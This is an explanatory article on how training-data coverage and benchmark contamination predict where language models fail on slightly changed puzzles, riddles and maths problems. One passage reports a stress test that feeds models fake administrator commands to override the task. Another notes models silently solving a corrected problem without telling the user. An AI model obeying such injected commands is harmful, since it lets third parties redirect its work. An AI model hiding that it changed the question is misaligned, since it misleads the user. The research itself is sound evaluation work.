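# How training-data coverage predicts where language models fail on benchmark problems

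## What does it mean for training data to cover a problem?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It learns to do this from text that its developers collect. Some problems appear in that text many times, usually with their answers, while others appear once or never. Coverage is how much of the training text bears on a given problem, from exact copies of it to examples of the method that solves it. Language models often solve a well-known problem but fail a slightly changed version of it, and differences in coverage are one possible explanation. If it is correct, someone who could search the training data should be able to predict which problems a model will get wrong.

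### Pretraining and post-training

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm goes through trillions of tokens of web pages, books, papers and code, adjusting the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. In post-training, developers train the model to answer questions. They show it examples of good answers and pairs of better and worse answers, and they let it attempt problems and reinforce whatever led to a correct result.

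Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because all of its training data is public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, a short stage on long documents, and then post-training of all the kinds just described. The midtraining data also included instructions with answers, and worked reasoning, to prepare the models for post-training. Exam-like material can therefore enter at almost any stage. The training distribution is the mix of text and tasks across all the stages, including how often each kind appears.

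### What a benchmark score is for

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering the problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly.

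The answers to a benchmark's questions are already known, so people read the score as an estimate of how the model would do on the many other questions that somebody could have written. The estimate is only reliable if the benchmark's questions resemble those others. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict success with larger numbers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that researchers nonetheless mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

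Test items in machine learning used to be new to the model by construction, because whoever designed the test split one dataset in two, and models trained on the first part and were tested on the second. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is no longer so. Developers now choose their own training data and often keep it private. Other people write the tests and often put them on the internet, where later web scrapes collect them. Evaluators also send test questions to a company's model, and the company may store them and later train on them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds other sources of overlap: blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that keep the structure of a question, post-training datasets in the style of a benchmark, and developers who deliberately include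 test items to climb a leaderboard.

Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close equivalents, in the training data. It makes benchmark scores an unreliable estimate of a model's ability, because a correct answer to a question the model was trained on, along with its answer, is very little evidence that it can answer new questions.

### The five rungs

Contamination, where the benchmark problem itself appears in the training data, is one end of a range of ways the data can cover a problem. An example problem is to measure exactly 4 litres using a tap and two unmarked jugs that hold 5 and 3 litres. One solution is to fill the large jug and pour from it until the small one is full, which leaves 2 litres in the large jug. The next step is to empty the small jug, pour the 2 litres into it, and refill the large one. Topping up the small jug then takes 1 litre, which leaves 4 litres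 in the large one.

A canonical problem is one that appears often in public text in nearly the same form, usually with its answer. The water jug puzzle is an example. A variant is a canonical problem with a small change to its wording, numbers, rules or answer. One tricky variant of the jug puzzle asks for 5 litres using jugs of 6 and 4 litres, which is impossible because these jugs can only measure even amounts.

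Training data can cover the original puzzle at five distances.

| Rung | What the training data might contain | What a model could get right from that alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The puzzle in the same words, with the six moves | This puzzle, by repeating the moves. It need not keep track of any water, and has nothing to go on if the jugs change size. |
| Semantic duplicate | A cook with a five-pint pail and a three-pint pail who needs four pints | The same puzzle in other words, if it matches pails to jugs. Still only these numbers. |
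| Other items of the same type | Solved puzzles with jugs of 7 and 4 litres, or 9 and 5 | This puzzle and many with new numbers, by following the usual run of fill, pour and empty. Perhaps not the impossible variant, if every puzzle in the data had a solution. |
| Examples of the method | A programming lesson on searching through possible states, or a page on greatest common divisors | Any two-jug puzzle, impossible ones included, if it recognises that the method applies. |
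| Component facts and terms | Subtraction, the meaning of "litre" and "full" | Whether a proposed move is legal and how much water it leaves. The model has to find the plan itself. |

The method is arithmetic, so a page that teaches it may never mention jugs. With jugs of 5 and 3 litres, one can measure 4 litres by filling the larger jug twice and using the smaller one to remove 3 litres twice, because 2 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 4. The amounts one can measure, up to the size of the larger jug, are the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the two sizes. That divisor is 1 for jugs of 5 and 3 litres, so every whole number of litres up to 5 is possible, but it is 2 for jugs of 6 and 4 litres, so one cannot measure 5.

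A model might solve a problem even if its training data covers only the component facts. Starting with empty 5-litre and 3-litre jugs, for example, only sixteen combinations of water levels are reachable. A model that can subtract reliably and has room to write out its attempts might therefore find the answer by trial and error, but few interesting problems have so few possibilities to try.

The boundaries between the rungs are not sharp. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), which searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates, counts a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This definition includes more general problems with the same solution. A lesson that sets and solves the two-jug puzzle for any sizes would count as a duplicate of the 5-and-3 puzzle, while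 the table above would put it under the method. The number of duplicates found therefore depends on the definition used. Some papers also use "coverage" in a different sense. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses it for the probability that a pretrained model gives to good answers, which is a property of the model and not of its data.

### Do the rungs have different effects?

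The ladder would be mere bookkeeping if training on any rung did the same thing to a score. Experiments in which researchers add the material themselves suggest otherwise. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, trained small open models further on general instruction data mixed with some leaked benchmark items, each of which the model saw three times. They then tested the models on the leaked items, on paraphrases of them, and on other items from the same benchmark, and compared the results with a model that had received no leaked items. One benchmark was MMLU, multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. The other was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model falls for common misconceptions. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the percentages of right answers were these:

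| Test items | MMLU, no leak | MMLU, leak | TruthfulQA, no leak | TruthfulQA, leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leaked items | 57.6 | 92.1 | 47.4 | 98.6 |
| Paraphrases of them | 56.5 | 90.1 | 46.7 | 98.1 |
| Other items of the benchmark | 54.9 | 66.9 | 45.2 | 92.8 |

Rewording a test question does little to reduce how much training on it helps a model. Replacing it with other items of the same type reduces that help considerably on MMLU but hardly at all on TruthfulQA. This is plausibly because a law question gives little help with an anatomy question, while a model can learn from a few TruthfulQA items that the popular answer is usually wrong. Training on other items of the same type can therefore help a little or nearly as much as training on the answer itself, depending on how alike the items are.

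Spiesberger and colleagues got a result similar to the TruthfulQA one with MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short narratives. They trained Olmo 3 on either exact copies or semantic duplicates of half the items, and in both cases accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. When they trained instead on the passages from Olmo's training data that a standard similarity measure placed closest to the MuSR items, excluding duplicates, accuracy barely changed (65% to 69%). Text on a similar subject therefore doesn't count as coverage on any of the upper rungs. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, exact copies raised accuracy from about 46% to 63% on the copied half but only to 49% on the other half, while semantic duplicates raised it to 55% and 54%. Each of those figures has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the gap between 49% and 54% is too small to show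 that reworded examples teach something more reusable than verbatim ones.

Evidence for the method rung requires a different kind of study, because researchers can't easily add a method to trillions of tokens or remove it from them. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examined two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million documents from their pretraining data. For each of 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model, it estimated how much each document had raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer. The estimate approximates how that probability would change if the model were retrained with the document weighted slightly differently.

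For the factual questions, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared in the influential documents, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. Those documents tended to show how to do that kind of calculation, in formulas or in code, and a document that helped with one slope calculation generally helped with others. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can answer a problem by using the method, without having seen that specific problem in training. The evidence covers simple arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, all of which the models already did well, so it leaves open how closely the training data must match a harder problem for a model to solve it.

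### Three claims that people run together

People who explain a good score by saying "it was in the training data" may mean that the benchmark item leaked, or that the type of problem is common in the data. Often they also mean to suggest that the model cannot reason. These are separate claims, and evidence for one can have no bearing on the others.

Zhang and colleagues describe a well-known case in which OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, and said there was no contamination. An outside test then found that the model solved all of 10 problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones it tried. This suggests that the old problems, or their solutions, had leaked into the training data. Competition problems are common on the web, but evidently that was not enough for the model to solve the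 new ones. The test showed that GPT-4 could not solve those recent problems when asked in that way, but it did not show that the model cannot reason.

In other cases, models score higher because they have trained on similar problems, not on the test items themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models that had not yet gone through post-training. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Leaked test items could explain this lead, but so could practice, since developers had started around then to mix instructions and exam-style questions into pretraining. The researchers then trained every model on the same additional questions, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks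 before MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to a small and statistically insignificant difference.

A further check makes leakage look even less likely as the main cause. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models showed no clear advantage when the questions were fill-in-the-blank, but did show one when the researchers put the same questions into MMLU's multiple-choice format. If the newer models had memorised the questions, they should have had an advantage in both formats.

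Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this sort of practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, rather than cheating. That seems right, since someone who wants a model to solve jug puzzles should be glad if its training data is full of them. The score becomes a problem when people use it to compare models, or to infer from jug puzzles how well a model solves puzzles in general. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares the first problem to an exam in which a worse student can beat a better one by preparing more.

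Evidence that a model has seen benchmark items in training does not show that it cannot reason. That claim needs separate evidence, and what would count has long been disputed. If an item has leaked, a right answer doesn't show whether the model worked it out or remembered it, and a model may be able to do both. Spiesberger and colleagues found a great deal of contamination but warn against reading their work as a debunking. They conclude that the gains on benchmarks are confounded, and so partly shallow, but not that they are illusory.

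### Outside the training distribution, on which rung?

The phrase "outside its training distribution", which researchers often use for problems a model fails on, has no definite meaning until one specifies how similar a training example must be to count. Suppose a model's data contains hundreds of jug puzzles, but none with jugs of 6 and 4 litres. An impossible puzzle with those jugs is outside the distribution if only copies or semantic duplicates count, but inside it if any puzzle of the same type counts. If all the puzzles in the data had solutions, though, one might call the impossible puzzle a new type.

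Papers differ in how they define what is new to a model. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) favours tests in which no item is too similar to any training example, which still requires a decision about what counts as too similar. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) treats a new task, a new length and a new format as separate departures from the training data, so a problem can be new in one of these respects and familiar in the others. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that truly out-of-distribution data is hard to define for a model with very broad pretraining, and instead uses a toy model trained from scratch, letter by letter, on simple stories. GPT-4 wrote the stories, so they contain essentially no spelling mistakes. Stories with typos are therefore new to the model, but only in their spelling, since the plots and most of the words are like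 those in its training data.

Whether models "only work inside their training distribution" depends on the definition of coverage. If only exact copies count, almost any question a user types is outside the distribution, and the claim is false because models plainly answer many such questions. If component facts and terms are enough, almost nothing written in ordinary English is outside it, and the claim is close to empty. The claim has some content under definitions between these two, where one can ask how many puzzles of a type, or how many examples of a method, a model needs before it can handle a new one.

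## What happens when a well-known problem is slightly changed?

Researchers can't easily remove a kind of puzzle from a model's training data, but they can run an easier test by changing the puzzle. A model that has learned a method should be able to solve variants that call for the same method, as well as variants so easy that they need no method. A model that has mostly memorized the standard answer should do well only on variants where that answer is still right.

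If the jugs in the puzzle hold 5 and 4 litres instead of 5 and 3, and the task is still to measure 4 litres, the solution is to fill the smaller jug. Repeating the six moves of the original solution leaves 2 litres in the larger jug. This is a recitation error, which means giving the remembered answer to a well-known problem when the variant has a different one. A model can also answer wrongly because the variant is harder than the original, is ambiguous, or looks so much like a misprint of the original that a helpful reader would correct it. How much each of these matters depends on what the experimenters changed.

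### Changes that make the remembered answer wrong

For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words of each to remove the trick. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, and the question is how this is possible. The answer is that Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is the day after Sunday. The researchers gave all 60 questions to nine models ten times each, asking for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. A tenth model graded the replies, and its grades closely matched a human grader's on a sample of 240. It also accepted other sensible answers, such as that the cowboy arrived at midnight and left on Sunday morning.

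On average, the models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. The table's last column gives the share of genuine riddles that each model could continue almost word for word after seeing the first 40% of the text. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles continued almost verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
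| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |

The altered riddles are odd questions because their answers are so obvious that they can make readers suspect a catch. One asks how a man who arrives on Sunday and stays one night can leave on Monday. As a check, 100 adults each answered six of the same riddles. They solved 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones, whereas the models did better on the genuine ones. This suggests that most of the altered questions are clear enough as written, but people still missed about a fifth of them, so 100% would not be a fair target for a model.

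The comparison with people is limited, however, because most participants had no memorized answer to repeat. These adults failed to solve the original riddle half the time, and the researchers discarded the few answers from people who already knew it. Someone who had memorized all 30 riddles might also get the altered versions wrong.

In 90.8% of the wrong answers to altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick. Some of these are presumably recitation errors in the strict sense, where the model repeats the old answer. When a model instead invents a new trick, it mistakes an ordinary question for a riddle because of the many other riddles in its training data, nearly all of which do have a trick. Fascendini and colleagues argue that even if such data make looking for a trick a reasonable bet, the model has still failed to check whether this question needs one, which seems right.

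The completion test gives some evidence that memory of the individual riddle also matters. For each model and riddle, the researchers compared how closely the model's continuation matched the real text with how often it answered correctly, adjusting for differences in model ability and riddle difficulty. When the match was one standard deviation closer, the odds of solving the original riddle were 43% higher and the odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. This is still a correlation, but a weak model would do worse on both versions. We would expect opposite effects if memory helps with the original and interferes with the altered version.

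All nine models ran without thinking mode, in which a model writes out long working before it answers, and the request for a one-sentence explanation left them little room to correct a first answer. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro was a partial exception. It lost only 10 points on the altered riddles, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 63, although both could continue the same number of riddles from memory. A model that has memorized a riddle evidently doesn't always recite it, and coverage alone could not have predicted the difference between these two models.

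In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) included reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. They edited 97 well-known logic puzzles as lightly as they could to make each answer obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles".

One of the original puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They cannot, because each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero, and so equal. But the differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and steps of 3 never bring any of these to zero. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons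 instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all the chameleons end up maroon.

All ten models that attempted the full set did worse on the easy versions. GPT-4o fell from 75% to 20%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 fell from 88% to 60%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fell the least, from 88% to 74%.

Four people then read the solutions from eight of the models and found assumptions or steps from the original puzzle in 34 to 80 of each model's 97 solutions. Between 14 and 40 solutions per model were wrong and nearly identical to the original puzzle's solution, which makes them clear recitation errors. Borrowed steps did not always lead to a wrong answer. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that the 15, 15 and 17 chameleons can all become one colour, but it did so by working through the original impossibility argument and finding that it no longer ruled anything out. It did not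 use the fact that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off.

The unpuzzles may be harder than their makers thought. To check, Malek and colleagues wrote a third version of 64 of them, keeping the logic and answer but changing the setting. The chameleons, for example, became 31 Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever two fans of different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the nine models tested.

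| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 points. With 64 items, each score has a standard error of five or six points, so a small gain in any one model could be due to chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation for gains in all nine. The logic is the same in both versions, so the familiar wording probably caused the lower scores.

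It does not explain everything, though. o1 still solved only 59% of the problems that Malek and colleagues consider obvious. Some of those problems may be less obvious than intended. It is also quite possible that a model recognises the chameleon puzzle even when football fans replace the chameleons, since models that Chai and colleagues trained on leaked items did nearly as well on paraphrases of those items.

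Ambiguity is more of a worry in *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), which introduces 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The best models were close to perfect on the originals, but on the variants o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o 30%. In one variant, a dog crosses a river to its master on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting any fur wet, while the man is soaked. The river is frozen in the familiar riddle, but here the weather makes ice implausible, and the intended answer is apparently that the dog is bald. A model or a person could reasonably miss this. *PHANTOM RECALL* also rewrites 43 of the more open-ended variants as closed questions, in this case whether the river is more likely to be frozen or the dog to be bald. A wrong answer to the closed question is much better evidence that a model is reciting the familiar solution than a wrong answer to the open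 one.

### Does the model think it is correcting a misprint?

Some variants change so little that they look like typing errors. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, RoR-Bench, from Chinese brain teasers and children's puzzles. In one problem, two cars set out at the same time from cities 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h. The question is how long they take to meet, and the answer is 300 divided by 130, or about 2.3 hours. The variant changes one Chinese character so that the cars drive away from each other and never meet.

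Across 158 such pairs of text problems, average accuracy fell by 52 percentage points from the first version to the second. o1 fell from 86% to 30%, and DeepSeek R1 from 86% to 23%. But if a teacher put the second version on a worksheet, it would probably be a mistake, and an assistant that answered the question the teacher meant to ask would be useful.

Yan and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the prompt which guaranteed that the problem was correct and told the model to follow its literal meaning. The average gap shrank only to 47 points, but o1 rose to 41% on the variants and GPT-4.5 rose from 27% to 37%. Silent correction therefore seems to be part of the explanation, at least for these models. The added sentence is an imperfect test, because a guarantee that nothing is wrong with the problem could also lead a model to assume that the cars do meet. It also lowered Gemini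 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the original problems from 82% to 44%, and the researchers found that models given this prompt often became too strict about wording, for instance questioning what "fair" means when asked whether a game is fair.

Variants with no solution were the hardest. On a set of 32, no model scored above 15%. Yan and colleagues then added both the guarantee and a worked example of another unsolvable problem, which should have made it clear that "no solution" was an acceptable answer. GPT-4.5 rose from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek R1 rose only from 3% to 11%. R1's result is hard to explain as the model correcting what it took to be misprints. Even a model that suspects a misprint could say so, since the user may otherwise never find out that it solved a different problem.

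### New names, numbers and wording

Replacing the names and numbers in a problem is a milder change. The model can't get the variant right by repeating the old answer, but it can still use the old steps. Yan and colleagues told their annotators not to make variants this way, reasoning that language models handle new numbers well.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, found a simple problem that many models do not solve reliably when its numbers change. A girl called Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does one of her brothers have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers used four pairs of numbers, none above 7, and tested each model on each version at least 30 times per prompt. GPT-4 got one version right nearly every time and another almost never. In the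 main comparison, GPT-4o had the highest average, with 59% of answers correct, and many models with good benchmark scores were close to zero.

The researchers kept the description of the family and changed the question to find out whether the models had trouble with family relations or arithmetic. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last has the same answer as the original question, M + 1. Models that had failed almost completely on the original did well on all three, and their accuracy varied much less between versions. This suggests that the models could not reliably combine steps they could do individually.

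Simple differences in coverage do not easily explain these swings. Web text presumably does not contain many more examples of Alice with one combination of siblings than with another, yet accuracy ranged from near 0 to near 1. Perhaps particular pairs of numbers matter in some way that nobody has traced. Or perhaps the model has no consistent method for the problem, so small details affect whether it answers correctly. Nezhurina and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation. They acknowledge that their problems are not very diverse, and four to six versions of each template are too few to show much about which numbers cause errors.

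Coverage could explain another of their findings. They published the Alice problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, solved it almost perfectly, along with a version that replaced Alice with Bob, but did badly on a version about both Alice and Bob that was not yet public. The researchers suspect that the original had leaked into the training data. A month is not long for that to happen, so they also tested the effect of training on the problem. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that had scored near zero, on examples made from the original template. It became close to perfect on most of the original versions and good on the Bob version, but stayed poor on the unpublished one. This is shallow generalisation, in which training helps with new items of one test but not with a different test of the same skill. The experiment shows that a leak could produce Claude's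 pattern of results, but not that a leak occurred.

Reasoning models generally did better, but their scores varied widely. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek R1 scored 59%. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's written reasoning scored 0.3%, although it scored 94% on MATH-500, a benchmark of much harder math. o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% across three of the newer problem types, and their scores varied little between versions. The researchers could not rule out that these two models had trained on similar problems.

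The best-known experiment with new names and numbers is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled in new values. They also added clauses that looked relevant but were not. For example, a problem about how many kiwis someone had picked mentioned that five of them were a bit small. Adding one such clause cut accuracy by up to 65%, according to the summary in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026).

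The two results deserve different weight. When only the numbers change, a small fall in score can be due to chance. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 of them has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so a fall of two or three points on one such set is not evidence of memorisation. New values can also make the arithmetic harder, for instance if they are larger. Nezhurina and colleagues argue that GSM-Symbolic gives no conclusive evidence that strong models break down on simple problems, and that GPT-4o and even Llama 3 8B handle its problems well.

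A fall as large as 65% cannot be sampling noise, but adding an irrelevant clause tests something other than memory for the problem. Nearly every number in a school mathematics question is needed to solve it, so a model trained on such questions, like a pupil, may have learned to use them all.

Golsefid used the same 100 problems but kept their numbers unchanged. A language model generated altered versions in seven families, most with five levels of severity. Automatic checks rejected about a fifth of these versions, leaving 4,473 tests. Six families keep the correct answer the same: paraphrases, typing errors and other noise, format changes, irrelevant sentences, padding, and instructions that conflict with the task. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model being tested should refuse or point out what is wrong.

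On the unchanged problems, OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, scored 98%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 94%, GPT-4o mini 89%, and Phi-4-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, 72%. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost at most about three points on any of the first five families, even though the scoring gave more weight to heavier changes. GPT-4o mini was the only one of the four whose score dropped sharply with irrelevant sentences (68%) or padding (65%). The sensitivity to distraction that earlier studies reported therefore seems to affect only some models.

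The robust scores say little about memorisation. These are original GSM8K test items with their original answers, public since 2021, and a model that had simply memorised the answers would also do well on paraphrases. A better test is what happens when the remembered answer stops being right, and there the results were mixed. If a problem left out a quantity that one needs to solve it, the models noticed in 92% to 95% of cases. If it rested on an impossible premise, the three larger models noticed in only 7% or 8%, and otherwise they mostly did the arithmetic and gave a number. (An invented example would be a question about how many pages someone reads in a day of 30 hours.)

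A plausible reason for the difference is that a missing quantity stops the calculation, while a model can still carry out all the familiar steps with an impossible premise. The prompt's request for a final numerical answer may also have discouraged objections, although it didn't prevent them when a quantity was missing. More capable models were not better at flagging impossible premises. Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four on ordinary problems, flagged 47% of them.

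All four models also lost accuracy when Golsefid added conflicting instructions, which ranged from mild suggestions to fake administrator commands to override the task. o4-mini dropped to 87% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 74%. The drops probably have more to do with which instructions a model follows than with coverage, and it isn't clear that a model should always ignore the user's last instruction.

### New rules

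One can also keep the type of problem and change the rules. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, describe a task as a function f_w that maps an input x to an output y under a set of conditions w, which they call a world. The default world is the one used in most written examples of the task. Wu and colleagues changed w, which ordinary benchmarks keep fixed while varying x, and called the results counterfactual tasks.

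One of Wu and colleagues' 11 tasks is addition in base 9, where 45 + 38 is 84 instead of 83 because one carries at nine rather than ten. Other tasks used a programming language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and chess with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped. A model might fail such a task only because it overlooked the new rule, so they added simpler questions to check for that. In base 9, they asked for the number after a given one, and a model that has understood the rule should answer that 20 comes after 18.

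GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the counterfactual tasks but consistently worse than on the default ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that only work under the usual conditions. The models date from 2023, but the test design is still good because base 9 requires the same steps as base 10 and the numbers are not any longer. Base 9 is harder for people too, mainly because they have had little practice at it. Lack of practice is roughly what low coverage means for a model, so in cases like this we cannot fully separate difficulty from rarity.

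*HardcoreLogic* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to models with long reasoning. It tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 5,250 variants of ten puzzle games, such as Sudoku and Minesweeper, and on 1,389 ordinary puzzles. GPT-5 did best of the closed models, but even its accuracy fell substantially on the variants. The overall drop is hard to interpret because many variants have bigger grids or fewer clues, which would make them harder for anyone. The study also limited models to 32,768 tokens of reasoning or output and counted unfinished attempts as wrong, which lowers scores on puzzles that take longer.

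Looking at each kind of change separately is more informative. For each game, Liang and colleagues fitted a regression to estimate how many percentage points the open models lost, on average, from each change.

| Change | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|
| More to search (larger grid, more empty cells or more mines) | −39.1 | −25.5 |
| New form (letters for numbers; in Sudoku also irregular regions) | −23.1 | −0.1 |
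| New rule | −14.0 | −29.6 |

In ordinary Minesweeper, a number on the board is the count of mines in the eight surrounding cells. Under the new rule, it is the count of separate clusters of mines, so three mines in a row count as one. The researchers added clues to make the solution unique, which left a standard solving program with fewer decisions to make than on ordinary boards. The models' scores still fell by about 30 points. The drop may not be due to the rule's unfamiliarity alone, because working out which mines touch each other takes more effort than counting them, as Liang and colleagues point out, and the solver's decision count doesn't measure that effort. Unfamiliar notation alone, with letters in place of numbers, hardly lowered scores in this game.

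The Sudoku variants make recitation easier to catch. They add rules, such as requiring the digits on each diagonal to be different. The researchers chose puzzles that have several solutions under the ordinary rules but only one under the new ones, so a model that plays normal Sudoku will usually get a wrong answer. This required leaving more cells empty, which also makes the puzzles harder, so the estimated drop of 14 points probably overstates the effect of unfamiliarity alone. Even so, it is well below the 39-point drop from more searching.

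Some of the variants have no solution, and here too a model can give the right answer without valid reasoning. Liang and colleagues read a sample of replies that correctly called a puzzle unsolvable and found that the stronger models had usually given a valid reason. MiniMax-M1, the weakest model overall, more often gave no valid reason and seems to have said "unsolvable" because it had failed to find an answer.

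The researchers also classified samples of wrong answers from four of the models, using three other language models as judges and settling disagreements by hand. Misunderstanding the rules and using a strategy that did not fit the puzzle were both more common on the variants than on the ordinary puzzles, as one would expect if the models were falling back on the ordinary game. But the most common error overall was a false statement in the working, which a model can make just as easily in a familiar game.

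## Why would training make common problems easier than rare ones?

Coverage can only explain the failures on changed puzzles if training makes frequent material easier to use than rare material. An ordinary program that can shift letters 13 places along the alphabet can also shift them 2 places, however rarely anyone asks it to. Language models differ in two ways. First, their training rewards predicting probable text, which favours familiar answers when the model's prediction is uncertain. Second, all the tasks in the training data share one set of parameters, so common tasks can take up capacity that rare ones need.

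### What next-word prediction rewards

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that one can predict where a language model will have trouble by looking at the task it was trained to do. They compare this to human back pain, which comes partly from walking upright on a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. Language models are trained to predict the next word (autoregression), and this training may still affect the results when someone uses a model for another task, such as decoding a cipher.

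The argument leads to separate predictions about the task, the output and the input. The probability of a task is the chance that a random piece of text illustrates it. Neural networks generally do better with more examples, so a model should do better on a common task than on an equally complex rare one. The probability of an output is how likely the right answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. It should matter whenever the model is at all uncertain, which is nearly always. The probability of the input, meaning the text of the question, should matter less, and mainly when the task requires a fact about that input that the model could only have learned if it had seen the input in training.

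Task probability is close to the middle levels of coverage, where the training data contains similar items or examples of the method. Output probability is a little different, because a sentence can be probable without having appeared in the training data.

All these predictions concern tasks in which a rule determines the answer, so probability should be irrelevant. McCoy and colleagues claim that rare tasks are harder for language models than common ones, but they explicitly do not claim that models cannot do the rare ones.

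### Ciphers, acronyms and sorting

The tests used the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mostly with a simple request for the answer and no written reasoning. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so the pattern of their scores is more informative than how high they are.

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Three of the 25 possible shifts are common on the web. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in online forums, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the natural textbook example. McCoy and colleagues told the models which shift to undo and showed them one encoded sentence with its solution. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% on each of the other 22 shifts.

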